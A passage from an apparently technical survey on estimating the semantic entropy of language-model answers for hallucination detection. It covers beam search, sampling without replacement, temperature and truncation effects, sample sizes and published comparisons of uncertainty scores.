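The proof doesn't apply to entropy, because there is no such limit on how much the answers outside the beams can add to it. Suppose ten beams with a total probability of 0.85 all have the same meaning, so the beam estimate is zero. That is correct if the other 0.15 consists of paraphrases, but if it is spread evenly over a hundred other meanings, the true entropy is 1.11 nats. In that case, the count-based estimate from ten ordinary samples would average about 0.48 nats, which is also too low but does show that the model's answers vary in meaning.

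The results favour beams for detecting unreliable answers. Fadeeva and colleagues measured the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score discards answers in random order and 1 if it discards the worst first. They tested five scores on six models, averaging over six question sets. Beams matched or improved on ordinary sampling in all 30 comparisons. For example, the ratio for the dissimilarity score rose from 0.505 to 0.543 on the base version of Llama 3.1. The advantage was clearest for short answers and became negligible at about seven tokens.

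They also report that the ratio for semantic entropy with Gemma 3 rose from 0.401 to 0.472 when they used beams instead of sampling. But the sampled version uses the unweighted average over classes that Aichberger and colleagues criticised, while the beam version uses the ordinary plug-in formula, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the beams.

### Diverse beam search

The strings from a beam search often share most of their words. Diverse beam search divides the beams into groups and penalises each group for choosing the same tokens as earlier groups. Aichberger and colleagues included it in their tests of SDLG and tuned the penalty for each question set. The table shows the AUROC for ordinary sampling and then for diverse beam search.

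| OPT model | TruthfulQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 0.846 → 0.686 | 0.744 → 0.697 | 0.804 → 0.808 |
| 6.7B | 0.781 → 0.637 | 0.764 → 0.714 | 0.822 → 0.823 |
| 13B | 0.896 → 0.819 | 0.758 → 0.720 | 0.838 → 0.841 |
| 30B | 0.864 → 0.788 | 0.767 → 0.713 | 0.831 → 0.837 |

Diverse beam search is clearly worse on the two datasets with longer answers and very slightly better on the one with short answers, probably because it rewards different words even if the meaning stays the same. In a sentence about Einstein, for example, it can avoid the penalty for repeating words by replacing "proposed" with "introduced". When an answer is only a name, changing a word usually changes the meaning too.

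Park and Cho's results are more favourable to diverse beam search, which beat ordinary sampling at temperature 1 in nine of eleven comparisons. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, since Aichberger and colleagues tuned the temperature of ordinary sampling. If ordinary sampling uses the better of the two temperatures Park and Cho tried, diverse beam search leads in only six of the eleven. Park and Cho also say they applied the same weighted estimation procedure to every sampler, but diverse beam search is deterministic, so it has no proposal probabilities from which to calculate importance weights.

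### Combining beams with ordinary answers

Adding some random answers can correct for what a beam search leaves out. Fadeeva and colleagues test a hybrid that takes $B$ strings from a beam search and draws the other $M - B$ answers from the model with those strings excluded. Each beam keeps its exact probability, and the random answers split the remaining probability equally. This is stratified sampling, like the treatment of SDLG's branches in the previous section, so the estimated class probabilities are right on average.

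Suppose each of the six meanings in the worked example has one wording. Four beams find A, B, C and D, which have a total probability of 0.90. Rescaling these to sum to one gives an entropy of 1.15 nats. If six random answers are instead used to estimate how the remaining 0.10 is split between E and F, the average estimate is 1.42, close to the true value of 1.43, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Estimates from ten ordinary answers average 1.15, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Real answers have more wordings, so the beams would cover less of the probability and the improvement would be smaller.

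Subtracting the beams' probabilities from the token probabilities at each step prevents the model from repeating a beam, and the remaining strings keep their relative probabilities. This is faster than drawing ordinary answers and discarding repeats of the beams, because here nine out of ten would be repeats.

In tests on 500 questions from each of two sets, the hybrid sometimes detected unreliable answers better than plain beam search, but the best $B$ varied and the gains were inconsistent. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore recommend plain beams as the default. The hybrid is safer for estimating the entropy itself because it also accounts for the rest of the distribution.

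### Sampling without replacement

A third way to avoid repeats is to sample at random without replacement, so that no string is drawn twice. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, do this by adding random noise to the log-probability of every possible string. If the noise has the form $-\log(-\log U)$, with $U$ uniform between 0 and 1, the string with the highest total is an ordinary draw from the model, and the $k$ strings with the highest totals are a sample without replacement.

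There are too many possible strings to add noise to each one separately, so their algorithm, stochastic beam search, builds answers from the beginning. It gives each partial answer a value equal to the highest total among all its possible completions. When it extends a partial answer, it draws values for the continuations on the condition that the largest equals the parent's value. Keeping the $k$ partial answers with the highest values at each step then finds the $k$ strings with the highest totals, and takes about as much computation as generating $k$ ordinary answers.

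Likely strings now appear less often than their probabilities would suggest, since each can appear only once. To correct for this, the analyst divides each string's probability by its inclusion probability, the chance that it enters the sample. If $\kappa$ is the total of the first string that just missed the sample and $\tau = e^{\kappa}$, the weight is

$$w(s) = \frac{p(s)}{1-\exp(-p(s)/\tau)}.$$

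Adding these weights within a class gives an unbiased estimate of the class's probability, but requires one extra string to find $\kappa$. The weight is almost exactly $p(s)$ for a string much more probable than $\tau$ and about $\tau$ for any string much less probable, so the method does something close to counting for rare strings.

This largely solves the paraphrase problem. In the earlier example, meaning A has 60 wordings with probability 0.01 each, and meaning B has one wording with probability 0.4. A typical sample of ten different strings contains nine wordings of A and B's one wording, with $\tau$ at about 0.057. Each A string has a weight of 0.062, for a total of 0.56, and B has a weight of 0.40. Rescaled to sum to one, the shares are 0.58 and 0.42, which gives an entropy of 0.68 nats against a true value of 0.67. Weighting the same ten strings by their raw probabilities would give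 A a share of only 0.18. A's rescaled share also varies about half as much between samples as a share estimated from ten ordinary answers.

Kool and colleagues found that rescaling adds some bias but greatly reduces the variance. They estimated the entropy over strings for three sentences in a translation task, repeating each estimate 100 times. Their estimates varied less than those from ordinary sampling at temperatures below 0.5, and about equally at 0.5. At higher temperatures ordinary samples contain fewer repeats, so forbidding repeats gains little. It should also gain little for long answers at temperature 1, while short factual answers have enough repeats to benefit. However, their experiment did not group strings by meaning. They switched off length normalisation and early stopping, and anyone adapting the code would need to do the same, because the weights are valid only for the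 model's exact string probabilities.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) draws a pool of $N$ strings, then chooses $K$ of them, favouring sets whose members differ. Using the whole pool cuts the relative variance of each set's estimated weight by a factor of at least $N/K$ compared with drawing $K$ strings directly. The method is useful for producing a short list of varied answers, but using all $N$ original answers gives a better estimate of entropy.

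### Asking the model for alternatives

The simplest methods are to ask for several different answers in one reply, or to show the model an earlier answer and ask again. Both work with any chat interface, but they change the distribution being measured. Suppose a model names Paris as the capital of France 99% of the time. Asked for three different answers, it may list Paris, Lyon and Marseille on every run. Counting them equally gives an entropy of 1.10 nats, whereas the entropy for the original question is about 0.06 nats. The list shows that the model can produce "Lyon", but not how often it would do so when asked the original question.

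Showing the model an earlier answer can distort the result in either direction, because the model may avoid that answer or repeat it. Park and Cho treat strong dependence on the earlier answer as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. To measure it, they tell the model that it gave a particular answer before, then ask the question again. With eight pairs of steered answers per question, this score had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.69 for two models on four question sets. For the same models and sets, semantic entropy from 16 steered answers scored 0.76 to 0.94, though with a stricter definition of a correct answer.

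If log-probabilities are available, the analyst can recover some of the missing information by computing each suggested answer's probability under the original prompt. As in the Bayesian method, the probability of an answer is a minimum for the probability of its meaning. The analyst can then treat the suggested answers as a fixed set of strings, like the beams in the hybrid, and draw ordinary answers to estimate the rest of the distribution. For long sentences, each wording has so little probability that this is almost the same as ordinary sampling.

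### Choosing between the methods

Corrections for unseen meanings don't apply to diversified samples. McCabe and Huang define the problem for independent draws from one distribution, and the Good–Turing estimate relies on the same assumption. Good–Turing would put the missing mass at 0.75 for the eight steered answers about the Hubble constant, which include six singletons, and at zero for the eight ordinary answers, which include none. The singletons in the steered sample mainly reflect the penalty on similar answers, so they don't indicate what the model would generate next.

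| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Possible correction | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDLG | Token probabilities, continuation of partial answers, gradients of the entailment model | Small; reuses part of the first answer | Approximate weights, or branches combined with ordinary answers | A forced token leads back to the same meaning, or has the wrong weight |
| Diversity-steered sampling | Control over token probabilities, retrained entailment model | Many entailment checks; answers generated in sequence | Importance weights | Nonsense answers, or uneven weights |
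| Beam search | Token probabilities and a custom decoder | About the same as sampling; little if beams are already in use | None for strings outside the beams | Rare meanings and paraphrases left out every time |
| Diverse beam search | As for beam search | Slightly more than beam search | None on its own | New wordings of the same meaning |
| Beams with ordinary answers | As for beam search, plus random sampling | Excluding the beams from the random answers | Exact beam probabilities, with the rest shared among random answers | Little gain when answers are long |
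| Sampling without replacement | Token probabilities and a custom decoder | One extra string | Inclusion probabilities | Little gain when repeats are already rare |
| Prompting for alternatives | Text only | Low | None from text; log-probabilities give minimum probabilities | Meanings that the model would almost never produce unprompted |

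## How temperature and truncation change the measured uncertainty

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more varied answers, but it changes both the true semantic entropy and how far an estimate from ten answers falls below it.

### Two effects on one number

If $a$ is the text so far, sampling at temperature $T$ raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results:

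$$p_T(v \mid a) = \frac{p(v \mid a)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u \mid a)^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a single token decides between two meanings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, and at temperature 2 they become 0.60 and 0.40. The table compares this two-meaning question with the six-meaning question from the worked example, assuming that a single token decides the meaning there too. Entropies are in nats.

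| Question | Temperature | True entropy | Average estimate, ten answers | Bias | Chance that all ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two meanings | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | −0.06 | 19% |
| Two meanings | 1 | 0.61 | 0.56 | −0.05 | 3% |
| Two meanings | 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.05 | 1% |
| Six meanings | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 | −0.19 | 10% |
| Six meanings | 1 | 1.43 | 1.15 | −0.28 | 0.1% |
| Six meanings | 2 | 1.70 | 1.41 | −0.29 | Below 0.1% |

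With two meanings, the bias hardly changes with temperature, so nearly all of the change in the score is a real change in the entropy. With six, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 increases the true entropy by 0.69 nats but the average estimate by only 0.60, because the rare meanings become likely enough to contribute noticeably to the entropy, while ten answers still miss many of them.

Temperature changes the entropy much more when the distribution has a long tail. The earlier model, which gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and spreads the rest over a thousand others, has an entropy of about 0.0002 nats at temperature 0.5, 1.02 at 1 and 6.60 at 2. An estimate from ten answers can't exceed 2.30 nats, so at temperature 2 it is too low by at least 4.3 nats, or about 65% of the true value.

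No single factor converts scores at one temperature into scores at another. Four equally likely meanings have an entropy of 1.39 nats at every temperature, since equal probabilities stay equal. This is well above the entropy of the six-meaning question at temperature 0.5 and slightly below it at temperature 1. Changing the temperature can therefore change which of two questions has the higher entropy, even when the analyst knows both entropies exactly.

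### Tempering tokens is not tempering answers

Raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single token's distribution, but it can lower semantic entropy, because temperature acts on tokens and one meaning may have many wordings.

In the earlier example, meaning A has probability 0.6, spread over 60 wordings, and meaning B has probability 0.4 and one wording. The effect of temperature depends on which token determines the wording. In the first row below, the first token determines the whole answer. In the second row, the first token determines only the meaning, and a later token determines which of A's wordings appears.

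| What the first token settles | Probability of A at 0.5, 1 and 2 | Entropy at 0.5, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and wording | 0.04, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.16, 0.67, 0.31 |
| Meaning only | 0.69, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.67, 0.69 |

At temperature 1 the two models are identical. Cooling makes A almost vanish in one of them and become more likely in the other.

Tempering whole answers would mean raising each string's total probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling once over all strings. That gives the first row for both models. Ordinary sampling rescales at every token instead, so it chooses the first token without regard to how many ways the answer can continue. An analyst therefore can't calculate the probabilities of complete strings at another temperature by taking powers of their probabilities at temperature 1.

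*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the correct token-by-token formula and describes temperature scaling as a way to stop one meaning from dominating. The first row is a counterexample, because raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases A's probability from 0.60 to 0.90.

### Truncation deletes meanings

Top-k sampling draws each token from the $k$ most likely ones. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Both set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

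In the earlier example, the model gives "Einstein" probability 0.92 and "Schweitzer" 0.08. With a nucleus of 0.9, "Einstein" alone reaches the threshold, so "Schweitzer" can never be sampled. Truncation therefore lowers the entropy from 0.28 nats to zero. Sampling more answers won't recover the lost entropy, and neither will a correction for unseen meanings, because such a correction estimates what the same sampler would produce next.

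Truncation can also make the entropy jump as the temperature rises. If the software applies the temperature before the nucleus limit, the entropy in this example stays at zero until the temperature reaches about 1.11. The probability of "Einstein" then falls below 0.9, the second name re-enters the nucleus, and the entropy jumps to 0.33.

Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 can remove up to a tenth of the probability at each token, and these losses accumulate over the whole answer. After twenty tokens, the remaining strings may hold as little as 12% of the original probability. Much of the lost probability may belong to paraphrases, but we can't tell from the sample how much.

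Truncation is useful because the tail of a token distribution consists mostly of unsuitable tokens. Suppose 50,000 unsuitable tokens share a probability of 0.01 evenly, and two sensible tokens share the other 0.99 in the ratio 7 to 3. The chance of drawing an unsuitable token is 11% at temperature 1.2 and 94% at temperature 2. An even spread is the worst case, but it shows why the two-token example is unrealistic at high temperatures. At temperature 2, a top-k limit would remove the unsuitable tokens, but a nucleus of 0.9 would not, because they hold most of the probability by then.

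Papers that report semantic entropy use quite different sampling settings. Kuhn and colleagues favoured a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 with a top-k limit of 50 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, moving from the first setting to the second raises the entropy from 0.43 to 0.61 nats. For probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, it lowers the entropy from 0.04 nats to zero. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) used a temperature of 0.5 and called this the original default.

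Settings can differ within one paper too. *Generating with Confidence* (2023), by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, used each model's default settings. Most models ran at temperature 1 without nucleus truncation, but LLaMA2 ran at temperature 0.6 with a nucleus of 0.9. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces the entropy of the 0.7 to 0.3 split from 0.61 to 0.49, so part of any difference in measured uncertainty between LLaMA2 and the other models comes from the defaults.

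### Reweighting answers from one temperature to another

Answers drawn at temperature $T_0$ can still give an estimate for temperature $T$, with $T_0$ serving as the proposal distribution. Each answer of $N$ tokens gets the importance weight

$$w(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_T(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)}{p_{T_0}(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)}.$$

When two meanings have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, answers sampled at that temperature can be reweighted to estimate the entropy at temperature 0.5. Each answer with the common meaning gets a weight of 0.845/0.7 = 1.21, and each answer with the rare meaning gets 0.155/0.3 = 0.52. If seven of ten answers have the common meaning and three have the rare one, their weighted shares are 0.845 and 0.155. The estimated entropy is then 0.43 nats, which is the true value at temperature 0.5.

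The calculation needs the whole distribution at each step, not just the probability of the chosen token, because the rescaling in $p_T$ sums over every token the model could have chosen. A list of the top 20 tokens is usually enough for a cooler target, because raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the small ones negligible. It is not enough for a hotter target, where the tail can dominate the sum. Some interfaces return even fewer tokens. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested five candidates per token from GPT-5.4 and received one.

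The weights become more uneven as answers get longer, as with other proposals that change every token. The table assumes answers with 20 independent tokens, each with two options of probability 0.7 and 0.3. Its last column gives a rough effective sample size, ten divided by the average squared weight.

| Drawn at | Target | Average squared weight, one token | Average squared weight, 20 tokens | What ten answers are worth |
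|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.16 | 19 | 0.5 |

Reweighting samples for a modest change of temperature does little harm here, but halving the temperature leaves almost no effective samples. Reweighting from cold to hot is worse than from hot to cold, because the cold sampler seldom draws the rare tokens that matter most at the hotter temperature. The many nearly certain tokens in real answers add almost nothing to the unevenness of the weights. Tokens that affect only the wording do add to it, so long answers can have very uneven weights even when one word determines the meaning.

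Answers sampled from the full distribution can be reweighted to a truncated one, with strings outside the truncated set getting a weight of zero. Reweighting can't recover the full distribution from truncated samples, because the truncated sampler never produces those strings.

### Log-probabilities from the wrong temperature

An interface may return log-probabilities computed at a different temperature from the one it used to sample the answer. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the OpenAI interface and vLLM, a program for running language models, typically compute them from the unscaled token scores, which is equivalent to using temperature 1 whatever the sampling temperature was. A comment in vLLM's code confirms this and adds that the older V0 sampler returned values computed after applying temperature and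 penalties. Upgrading vLLM can therefore change a probability-weighted estimate even if the answers stay the same.

Suppose an analyst samples at temperature 0.5 from the question whose two meanings have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. Each meaning has one wording, and the analyst receives log-probabilities for temperature 1. When both meanings appear, the sum over distinct strings gives 0.61 nats, which is the correct entropy for temperature 1, but the entropy at temperature 0.5 is 0.43 nats. In the 19% of sets of samples where only one meaning appears, the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.50 nats, which is not correct for either temperature.

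If the code also keeps duplicates, sampling squares each probability and the weight multiplies it by the original probability again, so each probability is cubed. In a large sample, the common meaning's share tends to $0.7^3/(0.7^3 + 0.3^3)$, or 0.93. The estimated entropy is then 0.26 nats, which is the value for a temperature of one third, although the samples were drawn at one half.

Length-normalised weights are close to equal, so they hide most of the mismatch and the sampling temperature determines the result. An analyst who runs the model locally can avoid the problem by passing the finished answers back through the model and computing their probabilities at the chosen temperature, with the same truncation.

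### No temperature is best everywhere

Researchers have mostly judged temperatures by how well the resulting scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models on TriviaQA and found the highest AUROC at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. They explained this as a compromise, because samples drawn at higher temperatures overlap less in wording and should cover more meanings, but those drawn at lower temperatures are more often correct.

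Later temperature sweeps found no such common optimum. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on four question sets. Semantic entropy from Falcon-40B worked best at a temperature of 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on the arithmetic problems of SVAMP. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature on TriviaQA was 1.0.

Pawar and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally left fewer questions on which all the answers had the same meaning, but they didn't consistently raise AUROC. On HotpotQA, the share of these single-meaning questions fell from 0.89 to 0.79 as the temperature rose, and AUROC rose from 0.634 at temperature 0.5 to 0.706 at temperature 1.2. On AmbigQA, AUROC fell between the same two temperatures from 0.700 to 0.461, which is worse than chance.

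Those AUROCs are for trained classifiers that combine semantic entropy with features of the token probabilities, so they don't measure how well semantic entropy works alone. Each question set also had only about 200 questions. The share of questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning is more directly relevant. Even at the highest temperature, about four in five HotpotQA questions would have a count-based entropy of zero, so it couldn't rank them against each other.

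More variety helps only if it appears mainly on questions the model gets wrong. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) measured the entropy of single tokens in worked solutions. On easy and medium questions, token entropy rose much faster with temperature in wrong solutions than in correct ones, but on hard questions correct solutions did not reliably have lower entropy. Sampling at a higher temperature might therefore help on easy questions and fail on hard ones, though nobody has shown this for semantic entropy.

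*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) gives a similar warning about a different score, which checks whether entropy changes monotonically over the steps of a solution. Solutions that passed were more accurate than the rest by 23, 17, 22 and 14 percentage points at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The paper's explanation is that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise, but the gap is largest at the lowest temperature. With 300 problems, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so these results don't identify a best temperature.

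### Spreading the answers over several temperatures

Monte Carlo Temperature, the method of Cecere and colleagues, draws each answer at a different temperature instead of using one temperature for all of them. In their experiments, the temperatures for each question's five answers were drawn without replacement from a list of five (0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0), so every question got the same set. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes similar schedules for sampling formal programs.

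Averaging the published AUROCs for the count-based estimate over all 16 combinations of model and question set gives the following.

| Choice of temperature | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best for each combination, chosen on the test questions | 0.756 |
| Monte Carlo Temperature | 0.738 |
| One value that did best on other models and question sets | 0.722 |
| One value chosen at random | 0.711 |

Nearly all of the advantage over the single best temperature comes from Falcon-40B, the only one of the four models without instruction tuning. The average gain is 0.057 for Falcon-40B and 0.002 for the other three models. Cecere and colleagues also found no significant difference between their method and the best temperature for each combination. They call this statistical parity, but it doesn't show that the scores are equal. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the method scored 0.753 and the best temperature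 scored 0.814. The best-temperature scores are somewhat inflated, since the temperatures were chosen using the same questions as the scoring.

Five answers sampled at five different temperatures estimate the entropy of the average of the five distributions, which is hard to interpret. For a token split of 0.7 to 0.3, that average has an entropy of 0.44 nats, almost the same as the entropy at a fixed temperature of 0.51, but the equivalent temperature differs between questions. Spreading the temperatures is a reasonable way to rank questions when there is no data for tuning, but it does not give the model's entropy at any particular setting.

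### Fitting the temperature to known answers

An analyst who has questions with known answers can fit the temperature instead. A model is calibrated if answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, asked whether fitting one temperature to the tokens of reference answers would also calibrate the model's confidence in meanings. The simpler of their two fitting criteria is to choose the temperature that makes the reference answers most probable.

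Lamb and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with ten answers per question. A single fitted temperature improved calibration over fixed values of 0.5 and 1, most clearly on questions without a supporting passage. It also beat two more flexible methods, one of which learns a separate temperature for every token. They argue that the flexible methods overfit to filler words, while a single value has to suit the whole answer.

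The fitted temperature also improved the ranking of questions. The table shows the AUROC of the count-based entropy for Qwen-2.5-7B, where a separate greedy answer to each question is graded right or wrong.

| Question set | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

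On the first two sets, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 gives most of the gain. Across the four ways of assigning confidence, the fitted temperature does best in 10 of 12 cases, and 0.5 does best in the other two. Lamb and colleagues also report higher AUROCs when they grade an answer from the most confident meaning class instead. That procedure counts the class as correct if any of up to four sampled members is correct, so the labels change along with the temperature, and the two sets of AUROCs aren't strictly comparable.

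Fitting the temperature makes sense when the goal is a trustworthy confidence score. The score may not measure how much a deployed system's answers vary, because the system may run at a different temperature.

Post-training makes it harder to choose a temperature. Lamb and colleagues note that calibration often worsens after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. If post-training moved a token from a split of 0.7 to 0.3 to one of 0.99 to 0.01, restoring the original split would take a temperature of 5.4, which would badly distort the probabilities of most other tokens. Pawar and colleagues found that, among wrongly answered questions, the sampled answers all had the same meaning in 39% of cases on AmbigQA and 99% on a set of financial summaries. Neither paper compares the same model before and after post-training, so they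 don't show how much of this agreement post-training causes. The closest evidence is Althoubi's finding that wrong answers match more often with reasoning mode on. A narrower distribution doesn't necessarily call for a higher temperature, since the post-trained Qwen model did better at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

### What to report

Two measurements are comparable only if their sampling settings match, so a report should describe those settings. For example, it might describe a measurement as a "count-based estimate from ten answers, temperature 1, top-k 50, then nucleus 0.9, no repetition penalty". It should also include the model version and whether reasoning mode was on. For a probability-weighted estimate, it should specify whether the log-probabilities include the temperature and truncation. If the analyst fitted the temperature or used a schedule of temperatures, the report should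 list the values.

Some interfaces fix the temperature or hide it. Writing "temperature 1" in that case is a guess, and the accurate entry is "provider's default, not disclosed", with the date. The analyst can sometimes infer the value if the interface returns log-probabilities for temperature 1. Suppose these give the two options of a one-token multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and 200 draws produce 169 and 31. The temperature is then about

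$$T = \frac{\log(0.7/0.3)}{\log(169/31)} = 0.50,$$

with a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.65. An option with a substantial tempered probability that never appears in 200 draws suggests truncation.

An analyst who sees only the text can't recover the temperature, but can sample answers to the same fixed set of questions at the start of every measurement. If the average entropy across these questions shifts by more than sampling noise, the provider has probably changed the model or its settings, and scores from before and after the shift should not be compared.

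## Choosing a sample size and checking that the estimate is useful

The sampling settings determine which entropy an analyst measures, and sampling more answers generally brings the estimate closer to it. An analyst needs far fewer answers to rank questions by entropy than to find a rare meaning or estimate the entropy in nats.

### What each extra answer buys

A meaning with probability $p$ is absent from $n$ answers with probability $(1-p)^n$. The table gives this chance of missing it.

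| Probability of the meaning | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers | Answers needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 299 |

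For rare meanings, the last column is close to $3/p$. An analyst checking whether a model ever gives a particular dangerous answer should use this column, because no entropy formula can identify an answer that is missing from the sample.

The first few answers reduce the missing mass most. In the worked example with six meanings, the expected missing mass is 0.28 after five answers, 0.15 after ten, 0.06 after twenty and 0.01 after fifty. McCabe and colleagues found the same pattern in real models by measuring how much each additional ten answers changed the estimated distribution over meanings. The first ten usually added the most information, especially on questions with several right answers, and the gain levelled off at a low value well before 100 answers.

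The estimate can be well below the true entropy even when more answers barely raise it. The earlier model gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and spreads the rest over a thousand others. A typical sample of 100 answers contains 90 with the common meaning and ten that each have a different rare meaning. The last ten answers raise the count-based estimate by only 0.01 nats, to 0.56, but the true entropy is 1.02.

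Each answer takes about the same amount of computation to generate, but the computation needed for grouping can grow faster than the number of answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) compares each new answer with one representative of every class found so far. This takes fewer than 600 comparisons for 100 answers with six meanings, but 4,950 if all 100 differ in meaning. Methods that use the similarity of every pair always need 4,950 comparisons for 100 answers. Each comparison can take two runs of the entailment model. McCabe and Huang estimate that their language model experiments took 30 to 35 GPU-hours, and grouping the answers took about three more days on a CPU.

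Published curves of AUROC against sample size flatten early. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, the AUROC of the count-based score rose more with the second answer than with the next three combined. Kuhn and colleagues saw no significant gain beyond ten answers. Pawar and colleagues tried six sizes from 3 to 20 and found that ten gave the highest average AUROC over six text question sets, though the best size differed between sets. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports a peak at about 11 answers for two other scores based on agreement between samples.

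These peaks may be noise. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a test of that size is too small to show whether 15 answers are slightly better or worse than ten. The evidence supports using five to ten answers per question for ranking.

### Testing the estimate against a reference value

A good ranking is weak evidence that an estimate of 1.1 nats is close to the true entropy. McCabe and colleagues use the probability-weighted estimate from 100 answers as their reference value, which they justify by noting that the information gain levels off. But this estimate, like any plug-in estimate, tends to be too low.

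The size of the shortfall depends on the question. For the six-meaning distribution, the entropy estimated from the counts of a hundred answers averages 1.40 nats, against a true value of 1.43. The average is 3.63 against 3.91 for fifty equally likely meanings, and about 0.56 against 1.02 for the model with a thousand rare meanings. The hundred-answer reference is therefore good when a model has a few common meanings and poor when it has a long tail of rare ones, which is also when corrected estimates differ most from the count-based estimate.

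An analyst can check a reference value by splitting the 100 answers into halves, estimating the entropy from each half, and comparing the average of the two estimates with the full-sample estimate. When there are a few common meanings, the bias is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so the full-sample estimate should fall below the true value by about as much as the average of the halves falls below the full-sample estimate. For the six-meaning distribution, both differences are about 0.03 nats. The check understates the error when the distribution has a long tail. For the model with a thousand rare meanings, the average of the halves is only 0.07 nats below the full-sample estimate, which is itself 0.46 nats below the true value.

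Singletons are a clearer warning sign there. Ten singletons among 100 answers imply a missing mass of 0.10, and applying the Chao–Shen correction to the same sample raises the estimate from 0.56 to 0.88. Reporting both the plain and the corrected reference would show how much a study's conclusions depend on which one it uses.

The comparison also doesn't test the grouping. The same judge groups the ten answers and the hundred, so if it splits one meaning into two, both estimates contain the error and can still agree. Simulations with known probabilities avoid a biased reference, but their distributions may not resemble those of language models. An estimator is therefore better supported if it does well in both kinds of test than in only one.

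### Which scores rank wrong answers best

McCabe and colleagues ranked their eleven scores by comparing the AUROCs of every pair on each model and question set, then estimating an overall order from the wins and losses.

Some of these methods don't use separate meaning classes. Kernel language entropy computes an entropy from a matrix of entailment verdicts for every pair of answers. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) proposed a nearest-neighbour score in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* because semantic entropy ignores how similar answers are within a class and how far apart the classes are. They argue that this omission matters more as models produce longer answers.

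| Score | 95% interval for its rank |
|---|---|
| Spectral count of meanings | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count of meanings | 1–4 |
| Entropy over strings | 3–4 |
| Hybrid entropy estimate | 4–5 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | 6 |
| Count-based entropy | 7–11 |
| Probability-weighted entropy | 7–11 |
| Chao–Shen entropy | 7–11 |
| Number of meanings seen | 7–11 |
| Good–Turing count of meanings | 7–11 |

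Two ways of counting meanings beat the standard entropy estimates, and counting the classes in the sample does about as well as the entropy. The ranks show which method wins more often, but not by how much. Surprisingly, entropy over strings ranks above semantic entropy here, although semantic entropy was designed to improve on it.

The best-performing counts probably do better because they use graded similarity between answers, which lets them distinguish between questions whose answers all fall into one class. The Good–Turing count uses only the class sizes and does no better than the ordinary entropy.

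McCabe and Huang ran a second comparison with five models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters and six question sets, using up to 1,000 questions from each set. Five corrected estimators (Chao–Shen, Chao–Wang–Jost, James–Stein, Bonachela and SENECA) all had a higher combined AUROC than the count-based and probability-weighted estimates, but they differed by at most about 0.00055. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, that difference amounts to about 140 of the 250,000 pairs to rank. The spectral count, the hybrid entropy and a version of SENECA that uses the spectral count had the three highest scores, which again suggests that graded similarity helps.

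### Why a more accurate estimate hardly changes the ranking

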